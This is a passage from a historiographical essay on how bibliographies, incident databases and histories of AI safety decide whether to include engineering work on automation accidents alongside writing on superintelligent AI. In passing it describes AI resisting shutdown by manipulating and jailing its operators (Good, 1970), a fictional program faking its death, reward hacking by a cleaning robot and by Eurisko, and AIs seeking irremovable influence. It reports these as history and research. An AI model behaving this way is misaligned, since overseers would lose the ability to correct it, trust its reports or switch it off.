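Another bibliography shows that compilers can be more willing to include writing on accidents once the field exists. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) includes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), in which Dario Amodei and five co-authors discuss accidents in systems that learn, mostly using the example of a cleaning robot. They deliberately avoided resting their case on extreme scenarios. If their paper belongs on the list, it is hard to see why an older paper on accidents should be disqualified just because the harm it describes is modest.

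### A rule about scale

In *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020), Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues sorted publications by the size of the disaster discussed. A publication had to be explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of a risk that could kill roughly 10 million people or more, and fiction did not count. The compilers, at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, invited volunteers to judge titles and abstracts.

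Under this rule the Therac-25 paper fails and Borning's article passes, and nobody has to define AI. The volunteers then label each publication in a joint bibliography with one or more kinds of risk. CSER puts superintelligence under "artificial intelligence" and nuclear weapons under "war or terrorism". Its "system failure" class covers the end of civilisation through the breakdown of technology it depends on, such as the electricity grid or the internet. Leslie's worry about a network breakdown belongs there. Borning's article fits less well, because people can live without missile-warning computers, so it would probably go under war.

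However, a paper has to be found before anyone can judge it. Shackelford and colleagues searched the academic database Scopus for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "doomsday". None of their search terms appears in the titles of Borning's and Wiener's articles, or even in that of Yudkowsky's chapter. The search also covered abstracts, keywords and, for some phrases, references. A recent paper can therefore be included because it cites Bostrom's "Existential Risks", while an author in 1987 had very few works with such titles to cite. Scopus also omits many books. The search is sensible for current research, but it favours authors who use the later vocabulary, which is close to what Skinner complained about.

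The volunteers also disagreed a great deal. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications, and at least two people had read 5,961 of these. At least one reader marked 1,722 of the 5,961 as relevant, but two or more readers did so for only 628. Average agreement on the 1,722 was 56 per cent, close to the minimum of 50 per cent, which represents an even split. Agreement over all 5,961 was 87 per cent, because people found it much easier to agree on what to leave out.

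Volunteers agreed significantly more than average about publications on AI, but not about those on system failure or war, which would include most writing on catastrophic automation failure. Shackelford and colleagues suggested that some risks might define the field more than others, and warned against neglecting the rest. They also noted that their volunteers were not a random sample, so the pattern may partly reflect who took part. Still, the volunteers disagreed despite having the same written rule, and they would probably have disagreed about Borning's place in the record too.

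### A rule about events

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, records events rather than writings, and it includes the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. The entry, *Incident 27*, lists the Soviet Union as the alleged developer and user of an AI system that harmed "All Life on Earth". But an annotator wrote in the same entry that "The system was not AI" and concluded that there had been no AI harm. Software classified the incident under lack of capability or robustness. One copy of the entry lists a human as the main cause, while another copy in the database lists AI.

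The alarm counts as an incident under a broad definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The word "alleged" is important because the editors record public allegations without ruling on every fact. The guide is newer than the alarm's entry, but the editors were already using the same basic definition in 2022.

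Atherton and McGregor count a machine as AI if it has abilities commonly associated with human intelligence, such as perception, classification or prediction. This resembles the first of Parnas's two definitions. The Soviet system plausibly qualifies because it interpreted sensor readings as missile launches, while the NORAD machine that failed in June 1980 probably does not, since it only passed messages on. Editors also check that the harm would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. The Soviet alarm meets this criterion because Petrov would have had no decision to make without the false report.

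Near harm is harder to judge. Something outside the system has to prevent the harm, and a built-in safeguard that works as intended does not normally count. Atherton and McGregor classify a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot as a near harm, but usually not a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down. Petrov could count as a built-in safeguard, because their guide allows an AI system to include its human operators and the Soviet military had put an officer there to deal with warnings. But if his job was only to watch the network and tell his superiors about an attack, his doubts were not part of the design, and the alarm could be a near harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "AI incident" for actual harm, which would exclude the alarm in either case.

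The entry in the AI Incident Database shows that people now find it natural to classify a failed warning system as AI, or at least plausible enough to debate, but it isn't evidence that anyone did so in 1983. The database's editors admit that no clear line separates algorithms from intelligence, and they adjust their rules as new cases arrive.

A paper about automation failure cannot be an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls the definition "eventy" because a risk has to materialise before it counts. An editor could attach Borning's article as a source to an entry on one of the alarms he describes, if that alarm qualified. His main fear, an error during a crisis, would at most be an "issue", the editors' term for harm that has not yet occurred. Wiener's war machine would be even less likely to qualify, since nobody had built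 one.

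## Where histories of AI safety draw the line

Compilers of bibliographies and databases write down their rules for including works because several people have to apply them. A historian can choose works one at a time, so readers often have to infer the rule from what was left out. Most histories of AI safety begin with people who imagined machines smarter than their makers, and omit the engineers who studied accidents. A few writers begin with those engineers and pay little attention to smarter-than-human machines.

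### Ideas up to 1993

Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Singularity Institute at the time, stated a rule for what to include in his timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The timeline, which stops at 1993, lists significant new ideas and arguments about AI as a potential catastrophic risk. He left out works that dealt only with whether AI was possible, such as Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines, or only with when it would arrive.

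The timeline has 13 dated entries. It opens with an 1863 article by Samuel Butler, who expected machines to replace people as the dominant beings on Earth and wanted every machine destroyed. It ends with Vinge's essay on the singularity. I. J. Good has three entries, more than anyone else, and one of them shows he had described the intelligence explosion by 1959, six years before the chapter usually credited with the idea.

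Another of Good's entries comes from his 1970 article, where he considered the suggestion that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and choose older men who were not afraid of losing their jobs. It could later replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and then imprisoned. This machine clearly passes the resistance test, and Good described it 38 years before Omohundro published his argument about the chess robot.

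Some of these works are missing from the usual list of eight, but they only slightly weaken the claim that early writing on AI catastrophe was sparse. One is Julius Lukasiewicz's "The Ignorance Explosion" (1974), published in the academic journal *Leonardo*. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine might take over and make the human race redundant, but the article is only five pages long.

Four of the 13 entries rest wholly or partly on fiction. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program that spreads between computers learns to improve its own intelligence, then fakes its death so that it can grow in secret. Including novels makes sense in a history of ideas, because novelists can come up with ideas as easily as professors can. But because the timeline includes fiction, its length is not evidence against Yudkowsky's remark about the technical literature.

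Muehlhauser has no entry for Wiener or for any automation accident. His rule does not explain Wiener's absence, since the 1960 article in *Science* contained a new argument about machines that pursue the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to stop them. The absence of accidents depends on what he meant by AI. He included D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), in which the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and the computer takes over the world. He therefore counted a fictional nuclear command computer that seizes power, but not a real warning system that mistook the moon for missiles. Either could cause a global catastrophe, so the distinction is one of mechanism rather than scale of harm.

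The demand for new ideas also puts engineers at a disadvantage. When a reader suggested adding the film *The Terminator* because it is what most people think of when they hear about AI risk, Muehlhauser asked which important new idea it had contributed. That is a reasonable test for a film, but much of what Neumann and Leveson published would fail it, because it provided more evidence that known kinds of failure, such as false alarms, kept happening, instead of new ideas.

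### The charge of cherry-picking

Another reader complained that Muehlhauser had left out all the clever people who doubted the danger, and told him "You are creating a cherry picked set here." The reader meant sceptics of "foom", slang for the sudden leap in ability that might follow once an AI begins to improve itself. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993. The reader replied that nobody criticises an idea explicitly until it becomes popular, and that people who disagree simply express different opinions. Muehlhauser repeated that his timeline ended in 1993 and asked for any earlier criticism, but nobody in the exchange supplied any.

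Including Arthur Samuel would have partly answered the complaint. His 1960 refutation of Wiener, published in a leading journal, did not discuss self-improving machines, but it denied that a machine could have a will of its own. Muehlhauser's timeline includes neither Samuel's side of the dispute nor Wiener's, so the complaint was partly justified on this point.

The complaint was about sceptics, but its reasoning also applies to engineers. Bainbridge and Perrow worried about machines for reasons other than an intelligence explosion, so a search for arguments for or against superhuman intelligence would not find their work.

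Muehlhauser also defended the timeline against a reader who thought it a poor use of his time. He said that the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" by showing how many people had contributed, and could help predict how often people reach such conclusions independently. He had also seen a remote chance that the old literature contained a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but he had not found one. His failure to find one is only weak evidence that the older literature holds no such ideas, because his references include no work on accidents.

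### Stupid robots and misaligned ones

Issa Rice's *Timeline of AI safety* draws the line differently at its start, where the summary of the period before 1950 describes stories about robots that escape human control "through either stupidity or lack of goal alignment". This groups machines that fail to understand their task with machines that have different goals, as a joint count does.

The earliest row is the story of the Golem of Chełm, from the seventeenth century. Golems are not intelligent and carry out their instructions literally. This one grew enormous and uncooperative. In one version, a rabbi tricked it into letting him deactivate it, and it collapsed and crushed him. The next row is *Frankenstein* (1818), whose creature is intelligent and turns against its maker.

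Stupidity matters much less in the later rows. Rice aimed to include important fiction and "scientific speculation" from before 2000 as comprehensively as possible. The word *speculation* may explain a good deal, since an investigation of a real accident is not speculation. The effect is easiest to see by comparing the timeline's rows with what engineers were dealing with in the same years:

| Year | Has a row | Has no row |
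|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Edward Fredkin on controlling machines cleverer than people | The NORAD alarm caused by a test tape |
| 1985 | Isaac Asimov's "Zeroth Law" for fictional robots | Parnas's essays on missile-defence software |
| 1987 | Mitchell Waldrop's article proposing "machine ethics" | Borning's article on computers and nuclear war |
| 1993 | Vinge's essay on the singularity | Leveson and Turner's investigation of the Therac-25 |

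Rice's timeline covers AI safety, which it defines as the field concerned with reducing risks from AI. That definition does not require the harm to be global, so the Therac-25 is less out of place there than it would be in a timeline of catastrophes. The case for including Parnas and Borning is stronger than the case for Leveson and Turner, because Parnas and Borning both discussed AI by name.

Wiener does have a row, which cites a 2013 comment by Jonah Sinick noting how much Wiener's article had in common with Yudkowsky's thinking, and a 2016 article in which Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell credited Wiener with a clear statement of the problem. So the row is based partly on recognition from later writers on AI safety. The rows around Borning's date mention no such recognition of him. A compiler who relies on acknowledgements by writers in a field will tend to miss people those writers have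 not read.

The two timelines also overlap too much to count as independent evidence. Rice's row on Ryan's novel repeats Muehlhauser's plot summary word for word, and five other rows have the same citation. An omission in the earlier timeline could easily have been repeated in the later one.

Rice does add one work that bears on the sparseness claim, Richard Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Posner, a legal scholar, discussed the risks of advanced AI at some length and worried that machines might become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later judged that he had reached his views independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Like Leslie's book on extinction, Posner's is a substantial work on catastrophe in which AI is one subject among several, and Yudkowsky could have cited it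 in January 2006.

### From speculation to a discipline

Academic historians have drawn the line in much the same place. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) starts with the development of thought about AI and global catastrophic risk, then narrows to "AI existential safety", which means preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. A nuclear war from which humanity could recover would not qualify, so the narrower subject excludes much of the writing on accidental war, however AI is defined.

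One history of AI safety divides the subject into three periods. The first runs to about 2000 and consists mainly of speculation by Turing, Good, Lukasiewicz and Vinge. In the second, Yudkowsky and Bostrom reasoned about AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. The third began shortly after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, when advances in neural networks brought in money, researchers and experiments. The history leaves out Wiener, Perrow and Leveson.

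Burden and colleagues describe the ideas of the first period as purely speculative, with neither the formal framework nor the observations needed to support such grand claims. That is a fair description of Good's and Vinge's work. But engineers in the same decades had plenty of observations, from Three Mile Island, the Therac-25 and the American false alarms, as well as formal results, such as the theory relating programs to specifications that Smith discussed. Only the work on machines with goals began as speculation and later became science. People studying machines that fail were investigating accidents from the start, and Turing's successors could have read their reports.

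The same division affects how Burden and colleagues date the link between AI and nuclear war. They mention it near the end, in a section on newer developments, as one of several dangers beyond misaligned AI. Their source is a 2020 report on how AI could make nuclear forces less stable by changing sensors, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons. Borning had warned about AI in nuclear weapons 33 years earlier. The book does cover military AI, but in a chapter by Maas and colleagues that is separate from the history of AI safety.

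One of the catastrophes that Burden and colleagues describe begins like the accidents Perrow studied. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world in which AI systems run much of society and have picked up aims of their own in training. A local shock causes a few of them to fail, and the failures spread to others in what he called a "rapidly cascading series of automation failures". People are then left with powerful systems that seek influence and that nobody can remove. Perrow's theory of accidents in tightly coupled systems covers the cascade, but the outcome also requires machines with goals. It would be useful to know how loosely the systems would have to be connected for the failures to stay local.

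The chapter later covers some ordinary accidents too. Burden and colleagues describe tests in which a learning system has to reach its destination without hitting hazards, or do its task without unwanted side effects, and they expect such tests to help with self-driving cars. Nobody in these tests tries to stop the system, and nothing global is at stake. The history includes work on ordinary accidents when people who call themselves AI safety researchers do it, but leaves out Leveson's work on machines that killed people.

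### Histories that begin with accidents

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology starts from decades of experience with software in aviation, healthcare and other dangerous work. He says that people who build and regulate AI have "yet to" absorb the lessons, seven of which he takes from Leveson.

Dobbe can start there because he defines AI much more broadly than Yudkowsky does. His definition of an AI system includes people and institutions as well as software, and the software may use anything from hand-written rules to machine learning. An expert system in a chemical plant qualifies, and so would DARPA's battle manager together with the officers using it. Under this definition, unreliable automation is the ordinary case of AI failure, so a history of AI safety can include it without further argument.

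His approach treats an AI system as a controller, like the computer in Leveson's reactor. To control something safely, a person or machine needs four things:

- a goal, including the limits that must not be crossed
- a way to affect what is happening
- a way to observe it
- a model of how it works

Dobbe applies this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, with the help of software that scored people for risk. The scores influenced real decisions, but the system used inputs it should never have had, did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards to limit the damage. Many families fell deep into debt or lost their homes. More accurate scores would have helped some of them, but the safeguards would still have been missing.

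This analysis can account for a wrong goal, since the goal is one of the four conditions. Dobbe does not consider a controller that works around the people above it, and he does not discuss Good, Yudkowsky or Omohundro. His example of the AI safety literature is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he criticises for concentrating on the technical parts of a system and neglecting how people use it. None of his cases approaches a global catastrophe. His history omits early writing on AI catastrophe about as thoroughly as Burden and colleagues omit early writing on unreliable automation.

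Dobbe returned to the subject in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), after 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. The experts sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. According to Dobbe, they counted unreliable results, bias and loss of control as malfunctions. The official report therefore clearly groups a chatbot that gives wrong answers with an AI that escapes human oversight, although it concerns present and future risks and not old texts.

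Dobbe, an engineer, thinks the experts confused reliability with safety. Facial recognition can become more dangerous as it becomes more accurate, if the people using it want to persecute someone. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet aviation remains safe because forecasters correct them with new measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. He therefore considers it meaningless to call an AI model safe by itself. He also concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can state the safety requirements of a system meant for every purpose.

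The distinction helps to explain why the two literatures are hard to merge under the word *malfunction*. Both systems work perfectly, so neither is unreliable in the ordinary sense. The system used by Dobbe's persecutors serves its users' aims, while Yudkowsky's machine serves an aim that nobody has. A classification that keeps loss of control under malfunction has to broaden the word to mean any result that people did not want, and engineers can then no longer use it to identify what to fix.

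### Extinction and accident as separate fields

Some historians give each danger its own field. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) compared three areas of AI research to study how graduate students might learn to think about technology in society. They assigned extinction to AI safety, inequality to research on fair machine learning, and accidents to what they call human-in-the-loop autonomy, which covers robots and automated systems that work with people.

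The third area has a background in engineering that the other histories of AI safety lack. It grew out of research on remotely operated robots, which was close to ergonomics and accident analysis, and it adopted the aerospace industry's practice of combining mathematical checks with backup equipment. In the account of fair machine learning, Samuel's draughts program appears as the beginning of machine learning in general. Wiener had based much of his warning on such programs, so the same invention can belong to the history of either danger.

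The scheme ties each mechanism to a scale of harm. In it, accidents are physical mishaps involving a vehicle or a robot, while harm to all of humanity comes from an agent beyond its designers' control. Borning's accidental war would begin as an accident but harm all of humanity, so it fits neither field. Andrus and colleagues observe that engineers do not often concern themselves with humanity's survival. That is true of most engineers, but the computer scientists who opposed launch on warning and the missile shield did, and a history of accidents should include them.

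### What 383 papers are about

Counting papers might seem a fairer way to see what a field contains than choosing a few founders. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety research because they thought public discussion had narrowed to existential risk. They feared that this narrow focus would exclude researchers with other concerns, mislead the public about the field, and make people who doubt existential risk resist safety measures in general.

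They searched two academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers up to 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage of a system's life, such as design, training or removal. This produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, one of which was a timeline of AI failures. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, that gave no clear safety motive, or that applied only to one narrow use. That left 383 of the 2,783 papers.

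The remaining papers dealt with eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system makes mistakes because its data contain errors or unusual cases. Next came lack of monitoring, followed by badly specified systems, weak enforcement of control, unsafe exploration, deliberate attacks and changing conditions. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", which included machines that rewrite themselves, machines that resist correction, and the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology.

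The review shows that a large body of peer-reviewed work on AI safety has nothing to do with machines taking over, but it is much weaker evidence about the proportions of different kinds of work. The search could match any paper on making a classifier robust to noisy data, so the word "robust" accounts for some of the largest group's size. The databases also leave out most preprints and all of the discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the writing on existential risk appears, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. The review also counts some work on machines with unintended goals under weak enforcement of control, so the rarest category is only part of the modern equivalent of the strict count.

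The claim about history needs different evidence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh support it by pointing out that research on robustness resembles reliability engineering and that research on safe exploration resembles control theory. But their chart of papers begins in 2015, and a paper had to be mainly about AI to be included, so Bainbridge and Borning could not have qualified. A likeness between a paper of 2020 and the engineering of 1980 shows that the problems are alike, but not that the later work grew out of the earlier. Canguilhem warned historians to check that sort of inference.

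### Whether AI safety is a branch of engineering

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, also want a broad field, but not as part of engineering. They defend the "Safety Conception", which holds that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems.

Most people in the field would probably agree with this definition if asked, and several organisations define AI safety in similar terms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the concept people think they are using differs from the one that guides their decisions. Research on bias, misinformation and privacy aims to reduce harm from AI, yet people in AI safety often treat it as marginal or as belonging to another field.

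Harding and Kirk-Giannini blame two habits: describing the field's purpose in terms of catastrophes that future systems might cause, and thinking of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Both conflict with the simple definition, and they want to give them up. They ask which meaning of "AI safety" would be most useful, rather than how people use the phrase. Philosophers call this method conceptual engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the best meaning is the one that lets people judge every attempt to reduce harm on its merits.

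An engineering definition would be too narrow for them because they count proposals for governing AI and philosophical work on discrimination as safety research, and neither is engineering in any usual sense. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, by contrast, hope that engineering will bring the different kinds of safety research together. So people who agree that existential risk should not define AI safety can still disagree about whether Leveson's discipline should.

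The Safety Conception covers an unusual set of older texts. Rodd's "Safe AI: is this possible?" qualifies even though the harm is local, because the definition sets no minimum level of harm. Leveson and Turner's work qualifies only if the Therac-25's software was AI, which hardly anyone would claim. Good's 1970 article qualifies because he wanted people to discuss safeguards, but Moravec's *Mind Children* probably does not, since he was not trying to prevent the replacement of humanity. The definition was made for a field of research, and it cannot settle which of these works concerned a catastrophe. However, a historian of AI safety who uses it cannot leave out a failure merely because it was small or involved no malevolent machine.

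Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the dispute is about more than terminology. A field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with, how they judge each other's work, and whom governments invite as experts. Histories help set those boundaries because newcomers learn from them whose work they are expected to know.

### What the line does for those who draw it

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term *boundary-work* in 1983 for the way scientists describe science as distinct from other activities to win authority, money or independence. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science differently depending on what he wanted to separate it from. He emphasised its practical usefulness when comparing it with religion, and the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake when comparing it with the work of engineers and mechanics.

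Historians of AI safety have interests of this kind too, and some state them openly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that a broader view of the field could attract more people and funding. Dobbe recommends system safety as a model for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, which would give people trained in his discipline a larger part in regulation. Burden and colleagues end by calling for more research on existential safety, and describing the field as speculation that matured into a discipline makes such research easier to justify to a university. Andrus and colleagues argue that each of the three fields they studied claims legitimacy by presenting some social problem as one that its own techniques can solve.

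Muehlhauser's timeline gave a small institute's unusual concern a history going back to 1863. He also described old stories in terms from a book that Bostrom had not yet published, calling the robots of "With Folded Hands" a case of "perverse instantiation" and saying that Ryan's program made a "treacherous turn". These terms make the earlier writers look as if they were working towards the later theory, which is what Skinner called prolepsis.

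Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have studied the community that such timelines come from, in work that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite as "Building the epistemic community of AI safety". They trace the community to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism and the study of existential risk. They argue that web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold it together and shape what its members accept as knowledge. A forum timeline fits this description because new members learn from it which questions their predecessors asked, and it omits engineers who asked different ones.

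People can benefit from where they draw the line and still draw it correctly. Dobbe may be right that regulators need system safety even though his discipline would benefit, and resistance to correction may be a different danger from a stuck valve even though the Singularity Institute had an interest in saying so. Self-interest also does not explain some of the omissions. Muehlhauser left out Wiener, who was famous and whose article in *Science* would have strengthened Muehlhauser's pedigree more than most of the novels did. The most likely explanation is that Muehlhauser had not come across the article or had not noticed what it contained. Some of the engineers may be missing for the same reason.

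## Whether ideas passed from one literature to the other

Historians of AI safety may have left out the engineers' work because they had not read it, and writers on goal-directed machines may not have read it either. A resemblance between two texts cannot show whether one author had read the other. Reference lists are better evidence, because they record which sources an author acknowledged.

### The early reference lists

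Yudkowsky's 2001 report *Creating Friendly AI* lists 20 references, none of them by Perrow, Leveson, Neumann, Borning or Wiener. Six are works of fiction, and several others are about nanotechnology or the evolution of the human mind. The closest to a safety study is a 1946 Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear bomb could set fire to the atmosphere.

Absence from the same list proves little. Good and Vinge are missing too, although the report has a section on the Singularity, a term Vinge had popularized. The list's present form is also later than 2001, since it includes Bostrom's 2002 article and a web page accessed in November 2012.

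Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter cites Good and Vinge. It also mentions Chernobyl and the Y2K bug, but as familiar events, without a theory of why such failures happen. Bostrom's "Existential Risks" acknowledges that the United States and Russia might use their nuclear weapons by accident, but it treats nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence as separate dangers. Omohundro took his premises from rational-choice economics. Accident reports would have been of little use to him, because he was describing machines that pursue their goals effectively.

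Bostrom came closer to the engineers in *Superintelligence* (2014), when he discussed the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A program was selling a large number of futures contracts at a pace that depended on trading volume. Other programs began passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster and prices plunged. Bostrom concluded that simple components can interact in unexpected ways and that a risk can build up unnoticed until something goes wrong, which is close to Perrow's theory. He added that the program normally worked on a sensible assumption, that high volume means plenty of willing buyers, but kept following it after it stopped being true. Leveson would have called that an error in the requirements. But Bostrom presented both points as lessons of the crash, and his account came from American financial regulators.

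There is even less evidence that writing on AI catastrophe influenced writing on unreliable automation. Perrow's two properties and Leveson's hazard analysis do not depend on how intelligent a machine is, so neither relies on Good's or Vinge's predictions. The RISKS Forum was the most likely place for an exchange, since any reader could write in. McCarthy did, and Pereira told the tank story there twelve years before Yudkowsky drafted his chapter, but they were discussing missile defence and bank loans. With so many contributors, the forum may well have published a few remarks about superintelligence, but those would not show that engineers took up the idea.

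Two later works clearly cross from one literature to the other. Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in a conference paper of 2018, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, cite both Perrow and Leveson. These are the clearest links, though not a complete census:

| Work | Cites | Subject of the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel (1960) | Wiener | Whether machines can escape their makers' control |
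| Borning (1987) | Perrow | Tight coupling of American and Soviet forces |
| Yudkowsky (2001) | None of Perrow, Leveson, Neumann, Borning, Wiener, Good or Vinge | |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Good, Vinge | Machines that outstrip people |
| Maas (2018) | Perrow | Normal accidents in AI systems |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | Perrow, Leveson | Accidents at organisations that build AI |

The links before 2018 all stay within one literature.

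### Influence without a citation

*Creating Friendly AI* has a section titled "The Flight Recorder". The phrase comes from aviation, where investigators use recorders to reconstruct crashes. It is so familiar that Yudkowsky could have used it without reading any accident investigator, and hardly anyone would cite a source for it. Safety engineering could have influenced him in other ways that don't appear in his references.

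Fiction was another possible route. His list includes James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), in which people ask a computer to clear a ridge on the Moon quickly. It bombards the ridge with rock and nearly kills a survey team, because nobody had told it that this was unacceptable. Researchers then build a more capable computer on a space station to find out whether they could still switch off a machine that defended itself. Readers of the novel could therefore encounter both a badly specified instruction and resistance to shutdown without reading engineering journals.

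Yudkowsky also learned from a real program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which is described in a 1983 paper on the list. Eurisko searched for useful rules of thumb and rated them by their results. One rule raised its own rating by listing itself as the source of other rules' discoveries. Yudkowsky treated this as an early case of what he called the wirehead problem, in which a system pursues the sign of success instead of success. So at least one of his ideas about wrong goals drew on a documented software failure, though that failure came from AI research and not from the study of accidents.

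Texts can also resemble each other because they share a source. Wiener and Minsky both used the story of the monkey's paw, which each could have read independently. Hendrycks and colleagues retell the wartime worry about igniting the atmosphere, which also appears in *Creating Friendly AI*, but they cite a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord.

Independent discovery is as plausible as borrowing where the problem is easy to see. Bainbridge wrote in 1983, as Wiener had in 1960, that people cannot check a fast machine while it works. Anyone who had watched operators in a control room could have noticed this. Citations can also suggest influence where there was none, because an author may add a respected name to an argument that was already complete. It therefore helps to look at what a later writer did with a borrowed idea.

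### Safety engineering for superintelligence

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and Joshua Fox used the name of the older discipline in the title of "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence", which the philosophy journal *Topoi* published in 2013. They called for a new science of safety engineering that would produce machines with human-friendly values, which the machines would provably keep even while redesigning themselves. They thought it misguided to treat intelligent machines as moral agents with rights, or to rely on constraining a superhuman machine's behaviour.

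Yampolskiy and Fox took from engineering the idea that makers should design safety into a machine and be able to demonstrate it. But they looked for safety in the machine's values rather than in the whole system. Leveson wanted a machine's surroundings to limit the damage when its program went wrong, as the interlocks on the Therac-20 did. Yampolskiy and Fox expected such limits to fail against a machine smarter than the people who set them. If they were right about superhuman machines, much of Leveson's method would not apply to them.

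Yampolskiy and Fox borrowed safety engineering's name and ambition, but very little of its method. Their demand for proof also fits oddly with the field, since Smith and Leveson had both warned that a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. A proof that a machine will keep its values would therefore cover only the values as written down. If those were wrong, the proof would guarantee that the mistake survived every redesign.

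### Accidents in systems that learn

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) did more to bring the engineers' vocabulary into AI research. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his five co-authors defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of AI systems. They divided the subject into five problems, which they illustrated with a cleaning robot:

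- harmful side effects, as when the robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer
- reward hacking, as when it covers its cameras so that it sees no mess
- oversight that people cannot afford to give often enough
- unsafe exploration, as when it tries a wet mop on an electrical socket
- changed conditions, as when it takes habits learned in an office onto a factory floor

The word *accident* lets people discuss harm without implying that a person or machine was malicious. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept this advantage but changed the typical cause. In Perrow's theory, accidents happen when several small failures interact, whereas the paper's cleaning robot may break a vase with every part in working order, because its reward omits the vase. This case is closer to Leveson's chemical reactor, where the computer did what its specification required.

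A robot that covers its cameras is reward hacking. By the success test, it is pursuing a wrong goal, like the warehouse robot that scans one parcel all day. The paper still classes this as an accident, so the borrowed word covers both pursuing wrong goals and making mistakes in unfamiliar conditions.

Amodei and his co-authors also considered one branch of engineering, which works on the safety of machines in the physical world, and praised an effort to verify the American system for preventing collisions between aircraft. They observed that engineers in this branch had paid little attention to machine learning, for which their main tool, formal verification, was often not feasible.

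### Normal accidents with AI

Maas borrowed the theory of normal accidents as well as the term. In "Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'" (2018), he argued that even narrow AI often runs in opaque, tightly coupled networks and in competitive settings that reward speed. Errors could cascade through such networks too quickly for people to detect them in time. He inferred that large cascading errors were inevitable.

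Perrow had placed whole plants and organisations on his chart. Maas applied the theory to a technology used in many kinds of organisation, and he added competition as a source of danger. Perrow wanted society to give up nuclear power, but Maas drew a milder conclusion, using the causes of normal accidents to derive advice for regulators and people deploying AI. His argument does not depend on a superhuman machine, which makes it the most direct continuation of the older writing on automation. It also shares the older theory's weakness, because nobody had a scale for measuring how tightly coupled an AI system was.

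Hendrycks and colleagues cite Perrow in a survey explicitly about catastrophe. They sort the dangers of AI into malicious use, competitive races, organisational risks and rogue AI, and Perrow appears under organisational risks. One of their examples is Three Mile Island, where operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed because a yellow maintenance tag hung over the lights for some valves. They consider AI harder to manage than a reactor because deep learning lacks the theoretical understanding and highly reliable parts that reactor engineers can depend on.

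Hendrycks and colleagues accept that accidents are inevitable, but they want organisations to stop accidents from growing into catastrophes. They draw on research on "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous equipment such as aircraft carriers with very few disasters. Scholars of accidents had long treated this research as a rival to Perrow's theory. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two against the record of American nuclear weapons and mostly sided with Perrow. Hendrycks and colleagues use both without discussing the disagreement, though they warn that the practices of high-reliability organisations are not a panacea.

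Their design advice draws on the same mix of sources. They recommend loose coupling, which removes one of Perrow's two conditions for a normal accident. But they also recommend redundancy and many layers of defence, although Perrow had argued that extra safeguards add complexity and can cause new accidents. They cite Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* for several of these principles. They also adapted one of its diagrams, which places the technology within a wider system of corporations and other institutions, and so applied system safety in its original sense to companies that train AI.

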